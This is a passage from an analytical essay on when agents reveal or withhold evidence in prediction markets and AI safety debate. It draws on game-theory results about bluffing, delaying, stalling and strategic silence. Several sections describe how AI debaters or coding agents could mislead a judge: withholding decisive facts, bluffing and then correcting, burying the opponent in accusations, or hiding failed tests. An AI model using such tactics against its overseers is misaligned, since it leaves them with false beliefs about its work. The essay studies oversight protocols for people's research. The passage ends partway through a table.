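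With evidence like the customers', every agent reports honestly on its first turn, and this is the only equilibrium as long as each signal provides distinct information about the answer. As the previous section explained, a report of this kind is worth less the more predictable it is. Alice wants to leave Bob as little as possible to earn, so her best move is to reveal everything she knows, because that makes his signal as predictable as possible.

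Bluffing also scores worse than honesty here. Suppose Alice's 80 percent report points to heads, but she posts a forecast of 20 percent, and Bob believes her. She scores 1.2 bits less on turn 1 than she would have with an honest forecast. She regains only 0.81 bits by correcting Bob on turn 3, because Bob also uses his own report, so the bluff shifts his forecast less than it shifted hers.

With evidence like the voters', honest reporting is not an equilibrium if anyone moves more than once. The 60/40 pair is an extreme example. If Bob trusts Alice, she can hold a 1, post 60 percent as though she held a 0, and make him certain of the wrong answer. Under the log score, a certain forecast that turns out wrong scores minus infinity, so she earns an infinite amount by correcting it. Under the quadratic score, the gain is finite, but the bluff is still worthwhile. It loses her 0.07 points on average,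 relative to leaving the forecast alone, and the correction earns her 2.

Chen and colleagues show that Alice also gains from bluffing, though less dramatically, whenever signals are independent and each one always matters. Her loss from a bluff is the distance between the forecast her real evidence supports and the one her pretended evidence supports. Her gain is the average distance between those two forecasts after Bob's evidence has been added to each. Independence guarantees that the gain is larger than the loss, for the same reason that independent signals are complements.

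A sensible Bob would not trust Alice completely. Chen and colleagues analyse a game in which he expects some bluffing. Alice and Bob each see one coin and forecast whether both show heads, and Alice can only be honest or act as if her coin showed heads. With fair coins, by their formula, she bluffs one time in three when she holds tails. If Bob holds heads and sees a forecast that suggests Alice does too, he forecasts 75 percent instead of 100.

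Alice earns 0.415 bits in this equilibrium, compared with 0.311 if she were always honest and Bob believed her. The game doesn't allow her to pass. If it did, and Bob expected her to, she would earn 0.5 bits. Bluffing looks attractive in this example partly because the rules exclude silence, which would earn her more without deception.

### Games without a last turn

So far Alice has known which turn is her last. In many real markets she would not, because a trader can usually make one more trade before the market closes. Chen and colleagues therefore also study games that can go on forever. When the evidence is independent given the answer, honest reporting on the first turn is still an equilibrium, and it is the only one in which traders reveal all their evidence within finitely many turns.

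With independent evidence, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of turns. Suppose one did, with Alice making the second-to-last disclosure and Bob the last. Both would have to be honest on those turns. But Alice would gain by bluffing, letting Bob respond, and then correcting him on a later turn, so this can't be an equilibrium. The paper's remedy is to shrink the payments on later turns, which brings the forecast steadily closer to what the agents jointly know.

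### The race to delay

The 2010 paper showed that agents with independent evidence would not report honestly, but it left open what they would do instead and whether the general game had an equilibrium. *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) answered both questions for games with a fixed number of turns. It compares independent evidence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, where the question is about the finished picture. In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, an equilibrium always exists, and Alice passes on turn 1 in every equilibrium.

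With more agents, all of them have to wait except the one whose last turn comes first. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, Carol. Carol says nothing until Bob has taken his last turn, and Bob says nothing until Alice has taken hers, so Bob speaks on turn 5 and Carol on turn 6. Alice can speak on turn 1 or turn 4, since she knows that nobody else will reveal anything in between. A judge who stopped after three turns would have heard only from Alice or from nobody.

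Gao and colleagues fix the order of turns in advance, but they also consider what would happen if agents chose when to move. Their results suggest that with ten turns and two agents who could each use one, neither would reveal anything in the first eight. What happened after that would depend on how the market handled two simultaneous forecasts. They call the equilibrium in which everyone waits until the last possible moment arguably the worst for collecting information.

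Much real evidence is independent in neither sense, and their results for it are more limited. For a three-turn game in which Alice's signal has two possible values, they narrow her equilibrium strategies to three. She can report honestly, pass, or mix. When she mixes, she always posts a certain forecast for one value of her signal and sometimes posts the same forecast for the other. They also give a numerical example in which honesty is an equilibrium.

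In a simpler example from the 2007 paper by Chen and colleagues, the question is again whether two coins both show heads. Alice sees one coin, and Bob sees either the same coin or nothing, each with probability one half. Alice should report at once, because Bob can only duplicate her evidence.

### When everyone rushes and when everyone waits

Chen and Waggoner replaced the two kinds of independence with the more general categories of substitutes and complements, and extended the results from the log score to any strictly proper scoring rule. They call an equilibrium "all-rush" if each agent reports honestly before the next new agent takes its first turn. In an "all-delay" equilibrium, agents are ordered by their last turns, and each reveals nothing until the agent before it in that order has taken its last turn, as Bob and Carol do above.

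The two main theorems both assume that agents can infer each other's signals from honest forecasts. If the signals are strong substitutes, with strictly diminishing value, every equilibrium is all-rush, regardless of who holds which signals or the order of turns. If they are strong complements, with strictly increasing value, every equilibrium is all-delay. The second theorem uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter kind that rules out empty threats by requiring every agent to respond sensibly even after an unexpected move. For example, Bob can't get Alice to speak first by threatening to waste his only turn if she passes.

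The proof of the all-delay theorem works backwards from the end of the game:

1. On the last turn, the agent reports honestly, because nothing it does can affect any later payment.
2. Move back one turn at a time. If it is an agent's own last turn, the same reasoning applies, and the agent reports honestly.
3. Otherwise, suppose Alice has another turn later, and an agent who finishes before her has yet to speak. We have already established what happens on all later turns, so we know that some evidence B will come out before Alice's next disclosure, whether or not she speaks now.
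4. Let K be what everyone already knows, and let S be any part or blurred version of Alice's evidence that she might reveal now. Revealing S earns her V(K, S) − V(K) today. It also removes V(K, B, S) − V(K, B) from what she can earn later.
5. Because the signals are strict complements, S adds more once B is known. The later loss is larger than the gain today, so Alice reveals nothing.
6. Repeat the argument until you reach the first turn.

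The comparison in step 5 has to hold for every possible S, which is why the theorem requires strong complements.

The proof for substitutes also runs backwards but is simpler. An agent that considers waiting can instead reveal everything now and pass on all its remaining turns. The agent earns more for its evidence now than it would later, and it doesn't need to predict how anyone else will react.

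Chen and Waggoner also prove converses. If signals are not strong complements, some assignment of signals to agents and order of turns has no all-delay perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Likewise, if signals are not strong substitutes, some assignment and order has no all-rush equilibrium. Both proofs use the case where Alice moves first, Bob second and Alice third. Since she and Bob divide a fixed total, Alice chooses the first move that leaves Bob with the least. If the signals are not strong complements, some partial disclosure leaves Bob with less than silence would, so Alice discloses.

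The converses show that a designer can guarantee against delay for every order of turns only if the evidence is strong substitutes, so agents with mixed evidence may still delay. For mixed evidence, *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* shows that the market's equilibria match those of a simpler game in which Alice commits in advance to a rule for what to disclose.

### What the results assume

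These theorems describe idealised agents, so it matters which of the idealisations the incentive to wait actually needs.

The agents share a common prior, which means that they agree on how likely each combination of signals and answers is, and they know that they agree. An agent that misjudges how its evidence fits with the other agents' evidence may speak too early or too late. For example, suppose a missing length check in some code matters only if strangers can supply the input. A reviewer who doesn't realise this may report the missing check immediately.

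The agents are assumed to be risk-neutral, meaning they maximise their average payment and don't mind variation. In the 60/40 pair, a cautious agent would have even more reason to wait. If Alice speaks first, she loses money whenever the answer goes against her forecast. If she waits for Bob's honest report, she is certain to earn 0.74 bits when she holds a 1 and 1.32 bits when she holds a 0.

Alice passes because the order of turns is known, so she is sure to move again after Bob. If she might not get another turn, she has to weigh 0.028 bits now against a chance of earning 0.971 bits later. Provided Bob still reads nothing into her silence, waiting has the higher expected reward if she has more than about a 3 percent chance of another turn. A small risk that the judge will stop early therefore does little to deter her from waiting when evidence is this complementary, though it could be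 enough when evidence is only mildly complementary.

Each agent considers how its current report will affect its later payments, and it cares only about those payments. An agent with an outside interest in moving the forecast might behave differently.

*Signals that can be inferred from reports.* If Bob's forecast doesn't reveal his evidence, Alice can't combine it with her own. Chen and Waggoner therefore require that different combinations of signals always lead to different forecasts. The full 60/40 pair breaks this condition because two 0s and two 1s both lead to a forecast of 0 percent, and the two mixed combinations both lead to 100 percent. So the all-delay theorem doesn't cover the pair, and we had to work through it directly.

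Chen and colleagues' results on bluffing and endless games require only the weaker condition that changing one agent's signal while holding the other's fixed always changes the forecast. The 60/40 pair meets that condition.

When agents post only probabilities, an agent can profit from waiting only if it can infer something about the other's signal from the other's forecast. Suppose Bob thought Alice was equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. He would post 50 percent whatever he held, and Alice would learn nothing from him. This is the earlier example of the two fair coins, where neither agent can profit by waiting because neither forecast ever moves. If agents disclose the evidence itself, such as a line of code or a passage from a document, the second speaker doesn't have to infer it. Schemes in which AI agents show their evidence therefore make it easier for the second speaker to combine both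 agents' evidence, and so to profit from having waited.

### Shared facts and short horizons

Agents who all know the same facts have no reason to wait. If Alice and Bob both know both bits of the 60/40 pair, whoever goes first moves the forecast straight to the right answer and earns all 0.999 bits, and the other earns nothing. Chen and colleagues describe this as a race to cash in on shared information. The two bits are still complements, but Alice's full knowledge and Bob's are perfect substitutes, because once one of them has used it, the other has nothing to add.

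The delay comes from how the evidence is divided among the agents. Under this payment rule, two copies of a model that have read the same files should race to speak, but if each has read a different half of the files, the rule can make both wait. A test with shared files would therefore be weak evidence of how the agents behave when the files are split.

A myopic agent, one that treats each turn separately, doesn't wait either. On any single turn, the forecast it replaces is already fixed, so it can affect only the score of the forecast it posts, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice. A myopic Alice with one bit of the 60/40 pair reports it at once, scores 0.028 bits, and leaves the other 0.971 to Bob. Chen and colleagues point out that the original guarantee of honesty for market scoring rules applies only to myopic agents.

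For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the difference depends on how training assigns credit. If each message is credited only with its own improvement to the forecast, passing on turn 1 earns nothing and speaking earns a little, so training favours speaking. If every message is credited with the agent's total over the whole exchange, passing on turn 1 gets credit for the 0.971 bits that arrive on turn 3. Two systems with the same payment formula could therefore learn different behaviour, one to speak early and the other to wait.

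### Forums and contests

The incentive to wait can arise without a shared forecast. In *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums*, Jain, Chen and Parkes (2014) study a forum where someone asks a question and each user holds one unique piece of information. Users decide when to add their piece to what others have already posted. The asker closes the question once the combined answer is good enough and then awards points.

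In one version, which Chen and Waggoner connect to their own results, the asker picks a random threshold between the value of knowing nothing and the value of knowing everything. The user whose answer takes the total value past the threshold wins. A user's chance of winning is proportional to how much value their answer adds to the answers before it. If we measure value by the log score, the first user to post a bit of the 60/40 pair wins about 3 percent of the time, and the second about 97 percent. With the two 80 percent reports, the first user wins 60 percent of the time.

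Users whose information is complementary therefore do best to wait as long as they can, while users whose information is substitutable do best to post immediately. Jain and colleagues find that, for substitutes, if the best answer gets all the points, the only equilibrium is for everyone to respond in the first round. Unlike a prediction market, the forum doesn't need to learn the truth later, because the winner depends on the asker's satisfaction. An overseer who stops reading once convinced and rewards the last critique they read would create the same incentives.

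Chen and Waggoner extend the argument to machine-learning contests in which participants take turns revising a shared model. Each participant's reward is the amount by which its revision reduces error on test data, just as a trader's reward is the amount by which a trade improves the forecast. A participant whose data is useful only when combined with another's should wait for the other to go first. Whether data sets are usually complements or substitutes is an open question.

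Some payment rules encourage an agent to withhold information even when it has only one turn. In a dynamic parimutuel market, traders buy shares in an outcome at changing prices, and those who backed the right outcome split the pool. Chen and colleagues (2007) consider a trader who moves first, from an opening forecast of 50 percent, and knows that a perfectly informed trader will follow. If the first trader's true belief is p, with p above one half, the trader does best by moving the forecast to p² if p² exceeds one half, and by not trading otherwise. A trader who is 80 percent sure moves the forecast to 64 percent, and one who is 70 percent sure does nothing. The informed trader will buy so many winning shares that each one pays less, so buying early is worthwhile only at a low enough price. Under a market scoring rule, a first trader with either belief would move the forecast all the way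 to it.

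## How debaters exploit evidence that only works as a set

Agents rewarded for improving a forecast have no reason to wait to reveal facts that they all know. Debaters who know the same facts still have a reason to withhold some, because each wants the judge to see only the facts that favour its side. If the truth takes several facts to prove and turns are limited, the debater on the wrong side can win by keeping the judge from seeing all of them.

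### One fact per turn

Kovařík and Carey analyse this problem with a simple model that they call feature debate:

1. Chance draws a state of the world, described by a long list of features. Each feature is a number from 0 to 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge sees none of it, but knows how likely each possible list is.
2. The question concerns a quantity from 0 to 1 that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
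3. The debaters take turns, in a random order, until each has had N turns. On each turn, a debater reveals the true value of one feature.
4. The judge updates on the revealed features and reaches a final belief, without asking why the debaters chose those features.
5. Each debater earns the distance from the final belief to its opponent's answer, minus the distance from the final belief to its own.

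If the answers are 1 and 0 and the judge's final belief is 0.60, the first debater earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and the second loses 0.20. One debater's gain always equals the other's loss. Once the debaters have given different answers, one wants the judge's belief to rise and the other wants it to fall, whatever the truth is.

Neither debater has any private knowledge in this model. Complementarity causes trouble only because turns are limited, and a debater may not have enough turns to reveal a whole set of facts alone.

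The 60/40 pair shows how this works. Both debaters now know both bits, one argues that the bits differ, the other argues that they are the same, and each has one turn. Suppose one bit is 1 and the other is 0. The "differ" debater reveals the 0, which raises the judge's belief from 0.48 to 0.60. Revealing the 1 as well would settle the question, but this debater has no turn left, and its opponent spends its own turn on an irrelevant feature. Working through the other cases in the same way gives:

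| The two bits | True answer | Final belief if "differ" speaks last | Final belief if "same" speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 and one 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two 1s | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two 0s | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

When both bits are 0, the "differ" debater can mislead the judge with a true fact. If it speaks last, it reveals one of the 0s, which raises the judge's belief that the bits differ to 0.60. If it speaks first, it stays silent, because its opponent would respond by revealing the other 0.

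The table assumes that the debaters argue for 1 and 0. Kovařík and Carey show that when debaters can choose their answers freely, the best answers lie between the final beliefs that the two speaking orders would produce. If the bits differ, both debaters therefore answer 0.60. Both know that the correct answer is 1, but the payment rewards them for predicting the judge's final belief.

### One fact too many

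Suppose the question is whether three fair bits contain an odd number of 1s, and each debater has two turns. The bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the correct answer is no. As with the three coins earlier, the judge's belief stays at one half until the judge knows all three bits.

When the correct answer is "no", the debater arguing for it has only enough turns to reveal two of the three bits the judge needs. Its opponent has turns to reveal the third but would lose by doing so, and reveals irrelevant features instead. Although the debaters have four turns between them, the judge ends the debate with the same belief about the answer it started with. The same happens with the roles reversed when the correct answer is "yes".

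Kovařík and Carey use examples like this to show how sharp the limit is. If each debater has N turns, the debate always gives the right answer to a question that depends on at most N features. With N + 1 features, the average error can be one half, and the worst-case error can be 1, the maximum. For example, a debate with twenty turns, ten per debater, always gives the right answer when the question depends on ten features, but the judge may learn nothing when it depends on eleven.

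Some questions that depend on many facts are easier to debate. Kovařík and Carey also consider questions in which the first feature accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. Each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most L, then after each debater has taken N turns, the error is at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down. After nine turns each, for example, the error is at most L/8. The debate can stop early because a few facts determine most of the answer, whereas in the question about odd numbers any single fact can reverse it.

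### When one side only has to keep quiet

Some questions are much harder for one debater than for the other. Suppose a program is safe only if three checks are all in place, and the judge gives each check an even chance of being there, so the judge starts with a one in eight belief that the program is safe. All three checks are in fact in place. With two turns, the debater arguing "safe" can show two of them, which raises the judge's belief to one half. The opponent can keep it there just by not mentioning the third check.

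The judge's error grows as the initial probability of each check falls. If the judge gave each check a 1 percent chance, seeing two of them would raise the belief to only 1 percent. To get an error of exactly 1, Kovařík and Carey use features that can take any value from 0 to 1, and ask whether all of them equal 1. The judge gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the belief stays at 0 until the debater has revealed every feature.

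If a check is missing, by contrast, the debater arguing "unsafe" can prove its case in one turn. A debate can therefore be very bad at establishing that there is no flaw, even if it is very good at exposing one.

Evidence that only works as a set can also put the debater warning of danger at a disadvantage. In the code review, a debater who knows both dangerous facts but has only one turn can raise the judge's estimate no further than 30 percent. The debater arguing that the code is safe then wins by talking about something else.

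A claim can be fragile even if it doesn't depend on every fact being true. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If only 50 do, one mistaken paper among them reverses the answer, but if 66 do, 16 of them could be wrong without changing it. Their protocol lets a debater object that an opponent's case is too sensitive to single pieces of evidence.

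### Stalling

A debater can also use up its opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey start with a question whose correct answer is 1, then add a potential problem and a potential fix. The answer becomes 0 if the problem is present without the fix. Both are so unlikely that they don't affect the judge's initial belief. In their example, however, both are present, so the correct answer is still 1.

The dishonest debater reveals the problem, and the judge's belief falls to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. The two facts together leave the answer unchanged, but the problem on its own seems decisive. A failed test in a program's logs could be such a problem if a separate note explains that the test was broken.

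The tactic works better when the explanation is longer than the accusation. Suppose an honest debater has six turns and needs four of them to make its case. The remaining two turns are enough to answer two accusations that take one fact each to explain, but not a single accusation that takes three.

### Verdicts that swing, and the value of the last word

In some debates, each new fact reverses the verdict. Suppose the question is again whether the number of 1s is odd, but there are five bits, and the judge thinks each has only a 1 percent chance of being 1. In fact, all five are 1. The judge's belief that the number is odd then changes as follows:

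| 1s revealed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the number is odd | 5% | 96% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 100% |

After each surprise, the judge is confident that there won't be another. When each debater has two turns, the last speaker always wins. It reveals something irrelevant if the judge's belief already favours its side, and another 1 if not.

A judge with accurate initial beliefs would almost never see this case, since five 1s would occur once in ten billion debates. But Kovařík and Carey point out that this kind of behaviour might become the norm if the judge is biased. For example, if 1s are common but the judge thinks they are rare, many debates could swing this way.

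Speaking last never hurts a debater in a feature debate, because the last speaker has seen what it needs to answer and its opponent can't reply. Let H be the final belief when the debater trying to raise it speaks last, and L the final belief when the debater trying to lower it speaks last, so H is never lower than L. If both debaters give answers between L and H, as they should, the one who speaks last earns the distance between their answers, which can be as much as H − L. In the five-bit example, H − L is more than 0.9.

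Choosing the order at random is fair to the debaters but doesn't make the debate accurate. Any answer between L and H can win, and the truth must be at least half the gap away from one of them, so the worst-case error is at least that large. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking how much the debaters' rewards change when the order is reversed. If they change a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth.

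A small difference between the verdicts under the two speaking orders is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Whoever speaks last, the judge ends at one half in the debate about three fair bits and at 0 in the debate about exact values. Both debates pass the test, although the errors are one half and 1, respectively. The test can detect verdicts that depend on who speaks last, but it misses debates in which one side blocks the other by withholding evidence.

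The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues fits this pattern. With six pixels, and a liar who did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 81.5 percent of the time when it moved second and 67.4 percent when it moved first. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, those figures rose to 90.4 and 87.4 percent, and the gap between them shrank from 14 points to 3.

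With more realistic judges, order can matter for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), GPT-3.5 chose the side supporting the motion in 61 percent of debates when that side spoke last and 33 percent when its opponent did. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged competitions between four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke in the second half. In *When Order Matters* (2026), by contrast, language models debated in sequence, and a strong model influenced weaker ones less when it spoke last than when it spoke first.

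People may also favour the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 participants to judge debates about detective stories, in which both debaters had the same evidence. Participants identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a single speaking order, so some of the gap may reflect which stories were harder.

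These habits complicate the test because a judge who gives too much weight to first impressions could offset the advantage of speaking last. Reversing the order would then make little difference, even though the debate is unreliable.

### Independent pros and cons

Debate works better when each fact counts for or against the answer regardless of the others. Kovařík and Carey model this with features that are independent given the answer, the class of evidence that consists of substitutes under the log score. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed number, which is the probability of that fact if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

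final log-odds = initial log-odds + strength of fact 1 + strength of fact 2 + …

The facts add up to the same total in any order, so speaking last gives no advantage. Each debater uses its strongest facts. It loses nothing by presenting the best ones first, and has good reason to do so if the judge might stop early.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether some code has a flaw. One debater has three facts that multiply the odds of a flaw by 8, 4 and 2. The other has two facts that divide the odds by 4 and 2. If each debater has two turns and presents one fact per turn, strongest first, the odds end at (8 × 4) / (4 × 2) = 4, or a probability of 80 percent. All five facts would give odds of 8, or 89 percent. The judge's estimate is too low only because the first debater had no turn left to present the third fact.

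A judge can also estimate how much the missing evidence might matter. If both debaters started with their strongest facts, neither has anything left that is stronger than the last fact they revealed. In this example, one debater's weakest revealed fact changed the odds by a factor of 4, and the other's by a factor of 2. If the judge knows that only one relevant fact remains, that fact can't change the odds by more than a factor of 4. When evidence is complementary, there is no such limit, and a single unseen fact can decide the outcome.

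Independent evidence can still mislead a judge who stops too soon. Suppose one side has ten weak facts, each multiplying the odds in its favor by 1.5, and the other has two strong facts, each dividing those odds by 4. Taken together, the evidence gives the side with the weak facts a 78 percent chance of being right. After two turns each, the judge puts that chance at 12 percent. More turns steadily raise the estimate, which passes 50 percent once each debater has seven. In the debate about odd numbers, by contrast, extra turns make no difference until one debater has enough to reveal everything.

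The true side also needs evidence at least as strong as the false side's. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which every argument adds a fixed amount to the judge's score for an answer, plus a small bonus or penalty if that answer is true. With two possible answers, two debaters and a long enough debate, a bonus leads both debaters to give the true answer and a penalty leads both to give the false one, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to favor the other answer.

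### Limits of the model

The judge in feature debate knows the exact probability of every possible world but doesn't consider why a debater chose a particular fact. In the 60/40 pair, with one turn each, the judge never gets beyond 60 percent confidence. Yet ruling for the more likely answer is correct unless both bits are 0 and the "differ" debater speaks last. Averaged over both speaking orders, that is 92 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a judge who sees one bit at random. Each debater picks the bit that helps it, so the choice is informative, and a judge who reasoned about it could be much more confident.

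Economists studied this problem well before AI debate. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a listener who wants to side with whichever debater has most of five equally important points in their favour, but who has time for only two arguments. Both debaters know all five points. If only one debater speaks and any two favourable points persuade the listener, the listener errs in 10 of the 32 possible cases.

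A less literal rule reduces this to four errors. The listener numbers the points and accepts the case only if both arguments come from points 1 to 3, or both from points 4 and 5. A debater with three favourable points always has two in the same group, while a debater with only two often doesn't. If the second debater can answer the first, a rule that accepts only certain replies to each argument reduces the minimum to three errors. Under all these rules, the listener learns more from an argument by considering what else the debater could have said.

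Kovařík and Carey also exclude lies, reasoning that because the judge can check one feature per debate, an opponent who knows the truth can expose any lie and have the judge penalise it. This argument depends on shared knowledge, since a debater who has never read a file may not realise when its opponent misquotes the file, or know what to ask the judge to check.

The most important omission may be debaters' ability to make claims about several features at once. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each can reveal only one pixel but can say anything. If one player claims a pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal it and win. Leaving a claim unchallenged amounts to accepting it, so a player can establish many facts without revealing any pixels.

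In the three-bit example, a debater could similarly state all three values and invite its opponent to name a false one, so the judge would need to check only one bit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that with this kind of cross-examination, the amount a judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of facts, even if every fact matters. Kovařík and Carey themselves regard claims like the debater's as critical to the success of debate. Their examples therefore apply most directly to debates in which the judge believes only what it has seen.

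### Winning compared with informing

Later work, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), has kept the zero-sum structure. Agents in a zero-sum debate have different reasons to disclose evidence than agents who are paid for improving a forecast.

A debater gains by moving the judge toward its side, even when that side is wrong. If both bits in the 60/40 pair are 0, revealing one of them raises the judge's probability that the bits differ from 0.48 to 0.60, even though they match and the correct answer is 0. Under the quadratic score, an agent rewarded for improving the judge's accuracy would lose 0.26 points for this, but the debater arguing "differ" gains.

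Blocking also works differently in a debate. Once two of the three fair bits are known, any agent rewarded for improving the prediction would reveal the third, because doing so earns a full bit under the log score. But a debater whose side is hurt by the third bit will never reveal it, however much the judge would learn.

An agent with a single turn under a market scoring rule always reports honestly, but a debater with a single turn may prefer silence even when its evidence supports its own side. Suppose each debater holds one bit of the 60/40 pair, and the judge again takes the evidence at face value. Alice argues "differ", holds a 0 and speaks first. If she reveals her bit, the judge's belief in "differ" rises to 0.60. Bob, arguing "same", has a 60 percent chance of holding a 1, in which case he stays silent and the belief remains at 0.60. Otherwise he reveals a second 0 and the belief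 falls to 0. The final belief therefore averages 0.36.

If Alice keeps quiet, Bob reveals his bit only if it is a 1, which lowers the belief to 0.40. Otherwise the belief stays at 0.48. The average is 0.432, so Alice does better by saying nothing.

This result depends on rewarding debaters in proportion to the judge's belief, as Kovařík and Carey do. If the judge instead picks a winner who gets the whole reward, Alice always loses by keeping quiet, because the judge's belief never rises above one half. Revealing her 0 wins 60 percent of the time, so she reveals it. She would withhold the same evidence under the proportional rule, even though both rules are zero-sum.

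## What a judge can infer from silence

In the last example, Alice showed a 0. Bob, who argued that the bits match, could have won at once by showing a 0 of his own, but he showed nothing. The judge inferred nothing from his silence and kept the same belief, 0.60. A judge who knew that Bob held the second bit could have reasoned that Bob would have shown a 0 if he had one, so he must hold a 1 and the bits differ.

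Economists have studied inference from silence since about 1980. In their models, as here, the evidence is verifiable and the judge knows what the agent wants.

### Why good news comes out

Suppose an AI agent wants a judge to approve its code and has run four tests. The judge considers every number of failures, from zero to four, equally likely. A judge who inferred nothing from silence would expect two failures, so an agent with zero or one would do better to show its results. But once those agents show their results, a silent agent must have two, three or four failures, which is three on average, so an agent with two shows its results as well. Silence now means three or four failures, so an agent with three does the same. Only an agent that failed all four tests stays silent, so the judge can infer its result. Economists call this process unravelling.

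*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version, in which a salesman can withhold data on a product but cannot misstate them. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the estimates have the same average under either policy. Since they are also never lower than under full disclosure, the two sets of estimates must be identical. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant to the purchase from the salesman's reports. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

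No one argues against the salesman in this model, so only the buyer's suspicion pushes him to disclose what he knows. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a judge who reasons strategically and knows the subject and the parties' aims may not need competition between them. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed judge, although sharply opposed interests can reduce how much the judge has to know.

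Opposed interests help the judge most when both debaters hold the same facts, because each can reveal the facts that hurt the other. When evidence is private, the debater who would benefit from a fact may not have it. For example, if Alice has shown a 1 and Bob holds a 0, Bob's bit would win the debate for Alice, but only Bob can show it.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. This works because the items are independent given the product's quality, so how favourable each item is does not depend on the others.

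### When the agent may have nothing to show

Unravelling requires the judge to know that the agent has evidence. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. In his model, an agent may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, so an agent with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

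Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the coding agent ran its tests. An agent with up to two failures shows its results, but one with three or four stays silent, and the judge can't tell it apart from an agent that has no results. The judge therefore expects 2.43 failures from a silent agent, fewer than the three or four it would be hiding. If the chance that the agent ran its tests rises to 90 percent, only an agent with four failures stays silent, and the judge expects 3.29.

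An agent with several pieces of evidence can show some and hide others, which Hyun Song Shin called sanitization. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a hedge fund that can leave out the early part of its trading record. Investors don't know when the record began, so they can't rule out earlier losses however much the fund shows. Even so, the fund sometimes includes early losses that it could have cut. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that a fund with slightly more losses than gains would do better to show both.

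### A verdict on the 60/40 pair

The same doubt determines how much a judge can learn from Bob's silence. As before, Alice moves first and argues that the bits differ, then Bob moves second and argues that they match. Each may show a bit or stay quiet. The judge rules for the more likely answer, and the winner gets the whole reward.

Consider first a judge who ignores silence. The judge's belief that the bits differ starts at 0.48, so Alice loses unless she can raise it. If she holds a 0, she shows it, and the belief rises to 0.60. If she holds a 1, she loses whether she shows it or not, so we can assume that she shows it. Bob then shows his bit if it matches hers and stays quiet otherwise:

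| Alice's bit, Bob's bit | Probability | Bob's reply | Verdict if the judge ignores silence | Verdict if the judge knows Bob holds a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.16 | Shows his bit | Match | Match |
| 0, 1 | 0.24 | Stays quiet | Differ | Differ |
| 1, 1 | 0.36 | Shows his bit | Match | Match |
| 1, 0 | 0.24 | Stays quiet | Match (wrong) | Differ |

A judge who ignores silence errs exactly when Alice holds a 1 and Bob holds a 0, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In that case, Alice's 1 lowers the judge's belief to 0.40, and Bob wins by withholding his 0.

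A judge who is sure that Bob holds the second bit makes no errors. If Bob doesn't show a bit that matches Alice's, the judge infers that he can't and rules against him. Alice's silence doesn't cause errors either. If she holds a 0, she shows it, because showing it wins 60 percent of the time and silence only 40 percent. If she says nothing, the judge can therefore conclude that she holds a 1 and rule as if she had shown it.

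The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which Bob never shows his bit after Alice shows a 1. The judge then learns nothing from his silence, so the belief stays at 0.40, Bob wins every time without showing his bit, and the judge's error rate returns to 0.24. Jiang describes a similar equilibrium in which the hedge fund never discloses anything, and excludes it by assuming that an agent tells the whole truth whenever it loses nothing by doing so. For Bob, a milder assumption is enough, namely that he sees some risk in silence. He will then show a matching bit, because showing it wins for certain, while silence wins only if the judge doesn't count it against him.

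Now suppose Bob holds the second bit with probability L, whatever its value, and otherwise has nothing to show. After Alice shows a 1, Bob is quiet if he has no bit, which has probability 1 − L, or if he holds a 0, which has probability 0.4L. The total probability of silence is therefore 1 − 0.6L. The second bit is 0 with probability 0.4, and Bob is quiet whenever it is, so:

belief that the bits differ, given silence = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6L)

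This exceeds one half when 1 − 0.6L is less than 0.8, that is, when L is greater than one third. Silence raises the belief at any L above zero, but it changes the verdict only above that threshold. If Alice shows a 0 instead, the belief is already 0.60 and silence only raises it, so it exceeds one half at any L.

| Chance that Bob holds the second bit | Belief that the bits differ after Alice shows a 1 and Bob is quiet | Verdict | Judge's error rate over all cases |
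|---|---|---|---|
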